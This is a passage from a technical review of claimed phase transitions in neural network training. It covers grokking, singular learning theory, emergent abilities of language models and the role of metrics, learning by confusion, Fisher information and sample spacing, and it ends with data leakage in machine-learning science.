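When the data contain several features, each has its own threshold. Ladewig and colleagues use an example with feature strengths of 0.95, 0.55 and 0.3. As the penalty falls, a network with one hidden layer learns each feature when the penalty reaches that feature's strength. For two hidden layers, their formula gives thresholds of 0.371, 0.179 and 0.080. Without a penalty, training that starts from small weights passes close to the same partial solutions one after another, which is the staircase described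 above. The penalty turns these temporary plateaus into stable endpoints.

The exact results assume linear layers, unlimited data, and the same axes for input and label statistics. Evidence beyond these assumptions comes from simulation. Ersoy and Wiesner (2025), in *Geometry of Learning*, found additional transitions with more complex regression data and on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Their abstract swaps the two transition orders, but the body of the paper agrees with Ziyin and Ueda. *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks* (2025) likewise links each transition to the learning or unlearning of a feature.

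### Phase transitions in singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed, also describes a competition between accuracy and simplicity, but without an explicit penalty. A Bayesian learner keeps a probability distribution over all possible weights, called the posterior, and updates it as data arrive. A phase is a region of weights around one type of solution. With n training examples, the region's free energy is approximately

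F ≈ nL + λ ln n,

where L is the lowest loss per example in the region and λ is its learning coefficient. The coefficient measures how rare good weights are: the volume of weights within ε of the lowest loss shrinks roughly as ε^λ. A simple solution that many settings of the weights can produce has a small λ. The posterior gives each phase a probability proportional to e^(−F).

In this theory, a phase transition is a shift of the posterior from one phase to another as n or some other parameter changes. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.10 and λ = 1, and a more complex one has a loss of 0.09 and λ = 5. With little data, the posterior favours the simple solution. The two are equally probable when 0.01n = 4 ln n, at about 3,230 examples. Beyond that, the posterior favours the complex solution because its lower loss per example adds up.

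This shift is gradual, with the complex solution's probability rising from 10% to 90% between roughly 2,980 and 3,480 examples. It occurs at a finite n, where nothing is singular, so it is not by itself a phase transition in the physicist's sense. A shift can be one in that sense when the control parameter is something other than n. For example, if a hyperparameter changes which solution has the lower loss, the range of hyperparameter values over which the posterior shifts shrinks as 1/n, and the shift becomes a jump in the limit of infinite data.

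The theory describes a Bayesian posterior and does not predict what gradient descent will do. Like the deep network with a penalty, a network trained by gradient descent can stay in one phase long after another phase has become more probable.

### How much data a feature needs

Montanari and Wang (2026), in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, derive a threshold for gradient descent in terms of δ, the number of training examples divided by the number of input dimensions d. In their main example, each input is a list of d random numbers, and its label is z², where z is the input's component along one hidden direction that the network has to find.

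The hidden direction is hard to learn because z and −z have the same label, so their contributions to a simple average cancel. Montanari and Wang prove that after any fixed number of gradient steps, the weights of a very large system are still essentially uncorrelated with the hidden direction. Meanwhile, the network has started to fit chance patterns in its training set.

The next step depends on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how the loss curves around the current weights. Above a threshold δ_NN, the Hessian has an isolated negative eigenvalue whose eigenvector points partly along the hidden direction, so moving the weights along that eigenvector lowers the loss. Below the threshold, no such eigenvector exists, so the hidden direction can't be detected from the curvature.

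The predicted threshold for a single neuron with the GeLU activation, a smooth relative of ReLU, is about 6.0 training examples per input dimension. For another activation it is about 3.6. The best known efficient algorithm needs only 0.5, so at 1,000 dimensions the GeLU neuron requires about 6,000 examples for a task that the algorithm can begin to solve with 500. The threshold depends on the training method as well as the data, and it changes with the loss function, learning rate and initial weights.

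Montanari and Wang tested both predictions with 60 runs per setting in 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 dimensions. In each case the share of successful runs rose from near zero to near one around the predicted ratio. They calculated the predictions without fitting them to these results, which makes the agreement more convincing than a threshold read off the results afterwards.

One link in the argument is still a hypothesis, because the change in the Hessian is proved only for a fixed number of steps, while learning the direction takes a time that grows as log d. The predicted threshold also rises during training, from 4.35 at the first step to an estimated limit of 6.05, so a network of moderate size may learn at ratios somewhat below 6.

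The logarithm and the long wait in the S-curve have the same cause. Random initial weights overlap with the hidden direction by about 1/√d, or 0.016 at 4,000 dimensions, and this overlap then grows exponentially. Close to the threshold, the isolated eigenvalue merges with the rest of the spectrum and the wait becomes very long.

This combination accounts for grokking, in which a network generalizes long after it has begun to fit its training examples. In simulations with 5,000 dimensions, the GeLU neuron never found the direction at δ = 5, but found it after about 300 steps at δ = 10 and about 100 steps at δ = 15. In both of the latter cases, the training loss fell well before the test loss. At δ = 50, learning was fast and the delay almost disappeared. The steep drop in test loss over time is an ordinary S-curve, and the critical value is an amount of data rather than a point in training.

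In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, Kataria measured grokking times in 384 configurations of small networks on modular arithmetic. In the fitted power law, grokking time scales as the amount of data to the power −2.04 and the width to the power −0.27, so doubling the data makes networks generalize about four times sooner, while doubling the width makes them generalize only 1.2 times sooner. The power law gives a finite time for any amount of data, whereas Montanari and Wang's theory requires a minimum amount. The tasks differ, so both could be right. Kataria also reports a sharp boundary near a weight decay (a penalty on large weights) of 1.0 between configurations that grokked and those that did not. A critical value of weight decay could produce this boundary, but so could ending runs before the slower networks had generalized.

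### Grokking at several problem sizes

Bi and colleagues used finite-size scaling to look for a threshold in how networks learn modular addition, with the divisor p as the size variable. The control parameter f is the fraction of the p² possible sums that the network trains on.

For an order parameter they wanted something that reflects the network's internal organisation rather than its accuracy. They passed held-out sums through a small transformer, recorded its last hidden activations, and calculated how much variance lay along each of the activations' principal directions. The order parameter is

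m = ln(variance along the top five directions / variance along all the others).

If the top five directions hold 90% of the variance, m is 2.2, and if they hold 99%, it is 4.6. Earlier studies found that networks that grok this task reorganise their activations into a few periodic patterns, which should raise m.

The first sweep covered 13 primes, 10 training fractions and 50 random seeds, or 6,500 runs. A second sweep covered the critical region in more detail at larger primes.

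| | Broad sweep | Dense sweep |
|---|---|---|
| Primes | 13, from 53 to 251 | 6, from 149 to 397 |
| Training fractions | 10, from 0.15 to 0.80 | 11, from 0.36 to 0.46 |
| Seeds per setting | 50 | 50 |
| Crossing of Binder curves | 0.390 | 0.418 |
| Spread of crossings | 0.057 | 0.019 |
| AIC difference | 11.4 | 16.8 |
| Lowest Binder value, extrapolated | 0.001 ± 0.157 | −0.67 ± 0.11 |

In both sweeps the curves of m steepened with p, and the Binder curves for different primes crossed in a narrow range of f. The Akaike information criterion (AIC), which is lower for the formula that fits the data better, is lower for a power law for the growth of the fluctuation peak than for a curve that levels off. Both formulas have two free parameters, so the difference in AIC reflects only the size of the errors. With one peak per prime, a difference of 11.4 means that the levelling-off curve leaves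 2.4 times as much squared error as the power law, and a difference of 16.8 means about 16 times as much.

Whether the transition is continuous or first-order remains open. The broad sweep gave a lowest Binder value near zero, which suggests a continuous transition. The two largest primes in the dense sweep gave negative values, which a first-order transition can produce. But the distribution of m across the 50 seeds had a single peak, not the two that would indicate coexistence. The critical exponents were also unstable, with estimates of 1/ν ranging from 0.5 to 3.0 depending on which primes were compared.

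### How strong the grokking evidence is

The steepening and the crossings show that the boundary near f = 0.4 is not specific to one problem size. Its exact position is less certain, because the estimates from the two sweeps differ by 0.028, more than the spread within the dense sweep. The dense sweep used larger primes, so the crossing might rise with p, although neither sweep alone showed a significant drift.

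The Binder cumulant is less informative here than in a magnet because m, like a classifier's score, is not symmetric around zero. Bi and colleagues describe m as always positive. It would be zero if the top five directions held half the variance and negative if they held less, which evidently did not happen. Adding a constant to m would change the cumulant and could move the crossings. They tested one choice in the definition of m by replacing the top five directions with the top three, which gave consistent crossings, and with the top ten, which weakened the contrast.

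As with classifier scores, the cumulant is near 2/3 whenever the seeds agree, so a crossing mostly reflects the relative spread of the seeds at the two sizes. A few unusual seeds can change the cumulant a lot. If 48 networks had m = 1 and two had m = 10, it would be about −4.4. This is one reason the negative values in the dense sweep don't establish the order of the transition.

The fluctuation test has a related weakness. In a magnet, the susceptibility multiplies the variance by the number of spins. Bi and colleagues multiply it by the number of seeds, which is always 50, so their peak grows only if the variance grows. That can happen without any collective effect. If half the networks have grokked and half have not, the variance is a quarter of the squared gap between the two groups. Because m has no upper limit, this gap can widen as p increases, and a 50% wider gap would raise the variance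 by a factor of 2.25. All the seeds at a given setting also share one split of the data, so the variance reflects differences in initial weights and training but not in which sums the networks were trained on.

The levelling-off curve, A(1 − e^(−bp)), was a fairly easy alternative to beat because it can never grow faster than in proportion to p. A crossover whose fluctuations first rise faster than in proportion to p and level off later would fail the same comparison. Bi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only a simple alternative.

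Finally, runs with larger p made fewer passes through their training sets, because every run had the same limit of 40,000 steps with 512 examples each. At f = 0.4, the training set has about 1,100 sums for p = 53 and 63,000 for p = 397, so the limit allowed about 18,000 passes through the smaller set but only 325 through the larger one. Grokking involves a delay before the network generalizes, and in Montanari and Wang's model this delay is longest near the threshold, so some runs with larger p may have reached the limit before they generalized. Repeating the study with a limit that grows with the training set would show whether the crossing stays near 0.4.

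### A competing account based on gradients

Wang (2026), in *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, varies the network instead of the task and looks for the transition during training. Wang trained networks with 81 to 2,001 parameters and measured how far a disturbance in the gradients spreads. To do this, Wang places the parameters on an artificial graph at each step. Any gradient above the 90th percentile passes 30% of its value to its neighbours, which may then exceed the threshold and set off a cascade.

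The size of the largest cascade grows with the number of parameters N as N^D, and Wang calls the exponent D an effective dimension. D was 0.90 ± 0.02 before the networks learned the task and 1.20 ± 0.02 afterwards. The largest cascade in the biggest network was therefore about 18 times the size of that in the smallest network before learning, and about 47 times after. Independent random gradients gave an exponent of 0.99, and Wang interprets the rise of D past 1 as a phase transition.

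The task was XOR, the rule from the shortcut theorem, with only two inputs. It has four possible examples, and the networks were trained and tested on all four. No unseen examples remained to test generalization, so the experiment shows a sudden improvement on the training data rather than grokking. Wang acknowledges this and refers to a companion study of modular addition for the usual form of grokking.

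The baseline of 1 is also somewhat uncertain. Wang calculated it from the mean total size of the cascades, but the exponents for real training come from their peak size. A threshold at the 90th percentile also triggers about a tenth of the parameters in a network of any size, which by itself pushes the exponent towards 1.

D is an exponent fitted across network sizes, and Wang describes its change during training as continuous. A smooth change in a fitted exponent does not show that anything becomes singular at a particular time. A test for a singularity would measure the change separately in each network and check whether it sharpens as N increases. Wang's result could still usefully describe how gradients become correlated, and it doesn't conflict with the existence of a critical training fraction, because Wang did not vary the training fraction.

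### Dropout and the direction of a data trend

*Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks* uses dropout as a control parameter that experimenters can set directly. Dropout switches off a random share of a network's hidden neurons, normally only during training. The researchers varied the dropout rates for training and evaluation independently, using 10,000 to 60,000 MNIST digit images for training.

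The paper sorts the results into three phases by how the test loss changes with the number of training images N. In eumentia, which occurs with moderate dropout, the loss falls as N grows. In dementia, which occurs with light dropout in training but heavy dropout at evaluation, more data make the loss worse. In amentia, which occurs with very heavy dropout in training, the network hardly learns and the amount of data makes little difference. The overall pattern was the same in networks with two to five hidden layers and widths from 50 to 200.

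The study compared several sizes, N. At a training dropout rate of 0.1, the loss curves for different N cross at an evaluation dropout rate of about 0.6. The researchers also applied a scaling analysis to the data.

However, a smooth change can explain the crossing. In each phase the loss follows a power law, N^α, where N is the number of training images and α is negative when more data lowers the loss and positive when it raises it. If α passes smoothly through zero as the dropout rate rises, the curves for all N must meet at the rate where α = 0, because N^0 is 1 for any N. The curves also become steeper as N grows, but only in proportion to ln N, so they are about 19% steeper at 60,000 images than at 10,000.

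Fitting the usual scaling formula to such curves would give a ν of about 10, even though nothing in them is singular. In the BKT formula that the researchers prefer, the sharpening also depends on the logarithm of N, and a sixfold range of N makes it hard to distinguish a BKT transition from a smooth change in α. The boundary is still meaningful because it separates settings where more data help from those where they hurt, but the network need not change abruptly there.

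### Word formation in a small language model

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* reports results from a single model with 3.6 million parameters, trained to predict Shakespeare's text one character at a time. As training progressed, the researchers counted correct and incorrect words in the model's generated text, measured average word length, and compared the word statistics with a Poisson distribution, the pattern expected from independent random events.

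Several of these measures changed together early in training, when the output turned from fragments into words. The ordinary loss curves showed no such change. The researchers take the agreement between measures as evidence of a real reorganisation. But all the measures describe the same generated text, so they should change together once the model starts to form words, whether it does so abruptly or just quickly.

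The study uses one model, with training time as the only control parameter. Because it doesn't vary any size, none of the finite-size tests can be applied. The two-weight linear network also has a long plateau followed by a fast rise. Telling the two explanations apart would require varying a size, such as the vocabulary size of an artificial language, and checking whether the change keeps narrowing as that size grows.

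## Sharp curves produced by saturation, scoring and sampling

Even a curve that steepens with size may get its shape from how it was measured. A squashing function, a cutoff, an all-or-nothing score or the spacing of the samples can each make a smooth change look like a threshold.

### Saturation

Suppose a classifier's score depends on a single feature m, and m rises smoothly by one unit for each unit of the control parameter. The score is

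q = sigmoid(Λ(m − m\*)),

where m\* is the cutoff and Λ is the gain. The score is 0.1 when Λ(m − m\*) is −2.2 and 0.9 when it is +2.2, so it climbs from 10% to 90% over a width of 4.39/Λ. With Λ = 5 the width is 0.88. With Λ = 50 it is 0.088, and the curve looks like a step. The inputs are the same in both cases, and nothing happens to them at m\*.

Longer training tends to raise Λ. Suppose every training example lies 0.1 above or below the cutoff and has the correct label. The margin is then 0.1Λ, and the loss, ln(1 + e^(−0.1Λ)), keeps falling as Λ grows, so no finite value is best. Under gradient flow,

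dΛ/dt = 0.1/(1 + e^(0.1Λ)).

Λ starts at zero and reaches 5 at t ≈ 115 and 50 at t ≈ 15,200. Training about 130 times as long therefore makes the curve ten times as steep but does not change any decisions.

Wrong labels or a penalty on large weights stop this growth. If 10% of the labels in the example were wrong, the best margin would be ln 9, or 2.2, and Λ would settle at 22. The steepness of a score curve therefore depends on training time, the penalty and the reliability of the labels as well as on the system.

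Plotting the margin instead of the score exposes the effect. In the example, the margin is a straight line with a slope of 5 or 50, and dividing by the slope gives the same line in both cases. If m had a jump or a kink, the margin would have one too.

Saturation can also hide a real change. With Λ = 50, a score is already 0.99995 when m is 0.2 above the cutoff. If m then jumped to 0.8 above the cutoff, the score would barely change, but the margin would rise from 10 to 40.

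Margins should be saved during evaluation because, in single precision, a score rounds to exactly 1 once the margin exceeds about 17. Individual margins are also more informative than averages. An average score of 0.5 can mean that every input has a margin near zero, or that half the inputs have margins of +10 and half have −10. Only the second pattern suggests two distinct states.

AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the inputs, so multiplying every margin by ten leaves it unchanged. But it has a ceiling of its own. If the margins of both classes follow normal distributions with the same spread, and their means are d standard deviations apart, then

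AUROC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

| Separation d | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.983 | 0.998 | 0.9998 |

A signal that strengthens at a constant rate thus produces a fast rise in AUROC followed by a plateau. The detector keeps improving on the plateau, where the number of misranked pairs falls from 23 to 2 in every 10,000 between d = 4 and d = 5. A test with 100 examples of each class has only 10,000 pairs, so it can hardly detect this improvement. Plotting d instead of AUROC removes the bend.

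### Averaging independent evidence

Inputs at the same setting usually differ in m, which limits how steep the average score can become. If m is normally distributed with standard deviation s, even a hard cutoff gives a 10–90% width of 2.56s. When m is an average, this minimum width shrinks as the average includes more evidence.

Suppose a detector averages N independent pieces of evidence, each with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ at setting x, and gives a positive result when the average exceeds a cutoff c. The standard deviation of the average is σ/√N. For large N, the share of positive results is therefore close to

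Φ(√N(μ(x) − c)/σ).

This formula reproduces the usual signs of a phase transition. The curves steepen in proportion to √N, they all pass through one half where μ(x) = c, and they collapse onto one curve when plotted against √N(μ(x) − c)/σ. On an L by L grid, N = L², so near the crossing at x_c the curves collapse as a function of (x − x_c)L. This matches the scaling of the two-dimensional Ising model, where ν = 1, even though the sites here don't interact.

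For example, a detector might label an Ising chain cold when the average product of neighbouring spins exceeds 0.76. In a chain with free ends, these products are independent, and each has a mean of tanh(1/T). The table gives the share of chains labelled cold, calculated from the formula.

| Temperature | 100 pairs | 400 pairs | 1,600 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.998 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
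| 1.1 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.009 |

The curves sharpen and cross at T = 1, although the chain has no phase transition there. For the same reason, a detector that averages word scores over a text gives steeper curves for longer texts.

One check is to move the cutoff. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.3 moves the chain's crossing from T = 1.82 to T = 3.23. The same change moves the crossing for the magnetization of an infinite square grid only from 2.267 to 2.269, because |m| falls very steeply just below T_c. But this check can wrongly suggest that there is no transition. The square grid's energy passes through T_c without a jump, so the crossing of an energy-based detector moves with its cutoff even though the transition is real. A moving crossing shows that the cutoff sets the apparent threshold, but it does not rule out a transition elsewhere.

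The other check is to compute the variance of the average before applying any cutoff, then multiply it by N. For independent evidence the result is σ² at every size. In the chain at T = 1, it is 0.42 for any number of pairs. Short-range correlations raise the constant but do not make it grow indefinitely. At a continuous transition, the same calculation for the order parameter gives the corresponding quantity, the susceptibility, which keeps growing with size. The choice of quantity matters here too. For the energy of the square grid, the calculation gives a multiple of the heat capacity, which grows only as ln L, so detecting the growth requires a wide range of sizes.

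### Emergent abilities and the choice of metric

Many benchmarks for language models also apply a cutoff. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes the general case, in which a model has a continuous underlying score and the benchmark records only how often that score exceeds a threshold. A gradual improvement in the underlying score can then look like a sudden jump in the benchmark result.

This possibility became central to a dispute about large language models. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues defined emergent abilities as those that larger models have, smaller models lack, and extrapolation from the smaller models cannot predict. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the reported jumps in ability came from the choice of metric.

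Their argument starts with a model's loss per token (a word or word fragment), which usually falls smoothly as the model grows. The probability of getting one token right is p = e^(−loss). If an answer has K tokens and errors on them are independent, the probability of getting the whole answer right is p^K. The expected number of wrong tokens is K(1 − p). The table shows a made-up case in which K = 5 and the loss halves with each tenfold increase in size.

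| Parameters | Loss per token | One token right | All five right | Wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1.6 | 0.20 | 0.0003 | 4.0 |
| 1 billion | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 2.8 |
| 10 billion | 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 1.6 |
| 100 billion | 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.9 |
| 1 trillion | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.5 |

Exact-match accuracy stays near zero for the two smallest models and then rises sharply, while the number of wrong tokens falls steadily from the start. Small test sets exaggerate the contrast. The smallest model gets about one answer in 3,000 right, so it would usually score zero on a test of 1,000 questions.

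Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested the argument in three ways:

- **Arithmetic.** They gave models from the GPT-3 family two-digit multiplications and four-digit additions. With answers of four or five digits, accuracy jumped with model size. When they rescored the same outputs by the number of token edits needed to correct them, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance.
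- **Published benchmarks.** In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92% of the emergent abilities in a hand-labelled list appeared under just two metrics. One is exact match, and the other gives full credit if the correct option has the highest probability and none otherwise. For Google's LaMDA models, jumps under the multiple-choice metric disappeared under the Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probabilities.
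- **Image models.** They produced new "emergent abilities" on purpose. Small networks that compress and reconstruct images improved smoothly in squared error, but appeared to gain an ability suddenly when the metric counted only images with an error below a cutoff. Image classifiers did the same when they received credit only for getting several images right in a row.

The image experiments show that a metric can create a jump, and the arithmetic experiment shows that it did in a prominent case. These results don't show that every reported jump has this cause, and the paper explicitly leaves open whether language models can have emergent abilities.

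### Replies to the metric argument

The 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* objects that some tasks, including modular arithmetic and French–English translation, still show discontinuities. It also criticises the statistic that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used to screen BIG-Bench for jumps. This statistic divides the total change in performance by the square root of the median squared step between neighbouring model sizes. If four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the total change is 85 points and the square root of the median squared step is 10, so the result is 8.5. That is too low to count as emergent, even though the last step is 70 points.

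Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by pretraining loss instead of size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested them repeatedly during training. On eight of twelve benchmarks, performance improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which were exam questions and mathematical word problems, all three models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve.

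They repeated the test with continuous metrics on two of these four benchmarks, the multiple-choice MMLU and C-Eval. The probability of the correct answer also began to rise near a loss of 2.2. The Brier score improved earlier, but a model could achieve that improvement without knowing any answers, just by becoming less confident. With four options, a model that is always certain of a random one would improve its average Brier score from 1.5 to 0.75 by giving every option 25% instead.

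This result is good evidence against a pure scoring artefact on these benchmarks, but weaker evidence for a phase transition. Performance climbs gradually after the threshold, so the curve has at most a corner, and Du and colleagues had no size variable for testing whether the corner sharpens. The value of 2.2 also depends on their training text and how they tokenized it.

A continuous metric does not necessarily make performance predictable. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer et al., 2024) traces the calculation of multiple-choice accuracy step by step in five model families. On one science benchmark, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of questions. Rescaling the probabilities so that the available options added up to one reduced that share to about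 40%. Switching to the Brier score did not restore the correlation, and switching to accuracy weakened it further.

This is because the rescaled probability also depends on the wrong options. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the correct option from 0.01 to 0.02 and that of a wrong option from 0.005 to 0.03. Its answer is now wrong, although it has become better at predicting the correct option.

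Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, traced some jumps to another source, training only one model at each size. They trained small transformers to add numbers, using hundreds of random seeds per size, and tested them on longer sequences than those in training. At many sizes the results formed two clusters, with some runs succeeding and others failing. A researcher who trained one model per size would see a jump whenever models of consecutive sizes happened to come from different clusters.

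In such a case, the most common outcome can change abruptly even though the probabilities change slowly. If the share of successful runs rises from 40% to 60%, the most common outcome switches from failure to success, but the average moves by only a fifth of the distance between the clusters. In the addition experiment, the most common accuracy jumped at a certain size, while the share of successful runs and their average accuracy rose gradually.

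The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the largest loss on any token of the answer. They found the same pattern in a pretrained language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They made 80 copies of the model, reset the last attention layer and output layer of each to different random weights, and continued training on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When the questions made up 10% of the mixture, some copies scored near zero because they did not answer in the required format, while others scored 25% or more. All 80 copies of a model three times the size scored roughly at the level of random guessing or better.

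These results partly support both positions. Individual runs either acquire the ability or fail to, so the metric alone doesn't explain the gap. But the size at which a single run first succeeds depends partly on chance. In the addition task, successful runs first appeared abruptly at a depth of three layers or a width of two attention heads, well below the size at which success became typical. These thresholds look like a minimum capacity for the task.

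The dispute remains open. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) still predicts that apparent jumps should become gradual under a continuous measure, and says that a discontinuity in such a measure would count against this prediction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, concludes that the choice of metric explains only some reported cases, because researchers have also observed sharp changes in continuous metrics and internal representations. It leaves open which changes in behaviour reflect a change in the model's internal mechanisms.

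### Learning by confusion

In the addition experiment, a jump could depend on which training runs a researcher happened to sample. In studies of physical systems, an estimated threshold can likewise depend on how researchers space their samples along the control parameter. This matters most for learning by confusion, a method that van Nieuwenburg, Liu and Huber (2016) proposed in *Learning phase transitions by confusion*. It locates a transition without requiring labels for the phases:

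1. Choose a trial boundary, and label every sample below it 0 and every sample above it 1.
2. Train a new network on these labels and record its accuracy.
3. Repeat for boundaries across the whole range, and plot accuracy against the boundary.

At either end of the range all samples have the same label, so the accuracy is 100%. Suppose the samples are evenly spaced from a to b and change from one recognisable type to another at c. A boundary at c separates the types perfectly. A boundary c′ elsewhere gives different labels to samples of the same type, and the best possible accuracy is

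1 − min(c′ − a, b − c′, |c′ − c|)/(b − a).

For a range from 0 to 4 with a change at 2, the accuracy is 100% at 0, 2 and 4, and 75% at 1 and 3. The plot is a W, and its middle peak marks the change. If the samples are alike everywhere, the network can only guess the more common label, and the plot is a V with its lowest point, 50%, in the middle.

Van Nieuwenburg, Liu and Huber obtained a W-shaped curve for the Ising model. Its middle peak was slightly off T_c on 10 by 10 grids and at T_c on 20 by 20 grids. Unstructured random data gave a V-shaped curve, as expected. One weakness is that they stopped training "when a clear W-shape is formed". On a system whose behaviour is unknown, this rule could favour the result the researchers hope to find.

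### The best possible classifier

Arnold and Schäfer removed the uncertainties of training by calculating what a perfect classifier would output. For a given boundary, let A(s) be the total probability of drawing configuration s at the sampled settings below the boundary, and B(s) the total probability of drawing it at those above. The optimal score is

A(s)/(A(s) + B(s)).

The classifier chooses the more probable side, and its errors come from configurations that can occur on both sides. The middle peak in accuracy therefore occurs at the boundary where the two sides overlap least. This calculation involves no order parameter or singularity, so a peak alone does not distinguish a phase transition from a crossover. Arnold and Schäfer found such a peak in the Ising gauge theory, where the optimal accuracy on small grids is highest at the crossover temperature.

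The method also fails if the two sides hardly overlap wherever the boundary is placed, because accuracy is then close to 100% everywhere. Sparse sampling can create this lack of overlap artificially. A 20 by 20 Ising grid has 2^400 configurations, so hot samples almost never repeat, and a large enough network could memorise any labels they are given. Accuracy on the training data would then show no peak.

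A real physical change can also saturate a performance score. *The Learning by Confusion approach to identification of discontinuous phase transitions* (Richter-Laskowska, Kurpas and Maśka, 2023) applied the method to the Falicov–Kimball model, in which mobile electrons interact with fixed ions, and measured performance by AUROC. At low temperature the ions form a checkerboard. AUROC peaked at the critical temperature when the transition was continuous, but when it was discontinuous, AUROC stayed near 1 from the critical temperature to well below it, so the method could not locate the transition.

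The plateau occurred where the number of defects in the checkerboard rose quickly with temperature. In this range, a network could almost perfectly distinguish configurations from two temperatures only 0.005 apart, even though both belonged to the ordered phase. A network could therefore learn nearly any boundary in the range. The plateau widened on larger lattices, so a larger simulation did not solve the problem.

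A better classifier can give a worse estimate of the transition temperature. Arnold and Schäfer also studied ordinary supervised learning on the Ising model, using training data only from the lowest and highest temperatures, 0.05 and 10. At the lowest temperature practically every grid is perfectly aligned, so the optimal classifier treats any grid with a few flipped spins as hot. Its average score follows the probability of finding a perfectly aligned grid, and the estimated transition moves towards zero temperature as the grid grows.

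Small networks, early stopping and strong weight penalties brought the estimate back to T_c because they led the networks to learn a rougher rule. Longer training and weaker penalties moved it away again. These choices can therefore change the position of a threshold as well as the steepness of the curve. Learning by confusion avoids this failure, and its optimal peak lies near T_c for the Ising model.

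### Fisher information and the spacing of samples

The height and position of the confusion peak are closely related to the Fisher information,

F(x) = ⟨(∂ ln p(s|x)/∂x)²⟩,

where p(s|x) is the probability of configuration s at setting x and the brackets denote an average over configurations. It measures how strongly a small change in x alters these probabilities. If F = 100, a single sample can reveal a change in x of about 1/√100, or 0.1.

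*Machine learning phase transitions* (Arnold, Lörch and colleagues, 2023) proves that several neural-network indicators of phase transitions cannot exceed √F, up to constant factors. For learning by confusion, the proof covers a local version that compares only neighbouring settings. *Learning by Confusion Locates a Parametrization-Dependent Fisher Information Maximum* (Issa and Scalettar, 2026) extends the analysis to the original method, which uses the whole range of settings.

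They first derived an exact condition for the peak. Moving the boundary up slightly transfers a slice of samples from the upper class to the lower one. Samples in the slice that the optimal classifier assigned to the lower class become correct, and those it assigned to the upper class become errors. Accuracy therefore stops rising when the classifier splits the samples at the boundary evenly between the classes. In their Ising example, the share assigned to the upper class was 0.46 just below the peak, 0.50 at the peak and 0.57 just above it.

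The link with Fisher information (F) is approximate. If the distributions are roughly normal, the error rate multiplied by the length of the range is about 0.80/√F. With F = 100 and a range of length 4, the error rate is 2%. Accuracy is therefore highest close to the point where F is largest. Across six sweeps in four models of magnets, which included continuous and first-order transitions, the two peaks were at most 2.6% of the Fisher peak's width apart. A trained convolutional network's accuracy peaked at the same boundary as the optimal classifier's.

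The Fisher information depends on the variable that the researcher spaces evenly. For temperature sweeps, with C as the heat capacity, it is

- C/T² for samples evenly spaced in T,
- C for samples evenly spaced in ln T,
- CT² for samples evenly spaced in 1/T.

Multiplying the heat-capacity curve by T² moves its peak to a higher temperature, and multiplying it by 1/T² moves the peak to a lower one. The same Ising configurations, arranged on the three grids, therefore gave peaks at three different temperatures. At L = 32, the peaks' distances from T_c differed by a factor of two.

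With even spacing in T, the Fisher maximum stayed 0.016 to 0.019 above T_c from L = 12 to L = 32. Someone with data only from these sizes might conclude that the peak had converged and place the transition about 0.8% too high. On larger grids the heat-capacity peak is narrower, so the factor T² or 1/T² hardly varies across it, and the three estimates approach one another and T_c. Issa and Scalettar conclude that the sample spacing should count as part of any estimate made with this method.

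Different sampling grids can put the peak at different temperatures, as the Ising chain shows. For a long chain, C is proportional to 1/(T cosh(1/T))². The Fisher information is then largest at T = 0.48 for samples evenly spaced in T and at T = 0.83 for samples evenly spaced in ln T. For samples evenly spaced in 1/T, it rises with temperature throughout the range, so there should be no middle peak. Lengthening the chain multiplies the Fisher information by the same factor at every temperature, so these positions never converge. Learning by confusion should therefore produce a W-shaped curve on the first two grids, with the middle peak at a different temperature on each, although the chain has no transition at either temperature.

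## Signals that leak the answer

Leakage is information about the label that reaches a classifier through a route that doesn't exist in the problem it is meant to solve. Suppose a company trains a classifier to separate complaints from thank-you notes, but the two kinds of mail were saved under different file names and the name is part of the input. The classifier could score perfectly in testing by relying on the file names and still be useless on new mail.

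Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, gathered 22 reviews of errors in 17 scientific fields. The errors affected 294 papers, and every review reported leakage. Their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. These totals don't show how common the errors are, because the researchers looked for reviews that reported problems.

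Their taxonomy has eight types of leakage in three groups:

- The test data influence training. There may be no separate test set, preprocessing or feature selection may use all the data, or the same example may appear on both sides of the split.
- The model uses a feature it should not have. One study predicted high blood pressure from inputs that included the use of blood-pressure drugs.
- The test data differ from the cases that the claim is about. They may predate the training data, come from the same people, or leave out the hardest cases.

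Leakage can change a scientific conclusion as well as a score. Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined four papers that compared complex models with logistic regression for predicting civil wars. After they corrected the leaks, the complex models did not perform substantially better than logistic regression.

### Copies across the split

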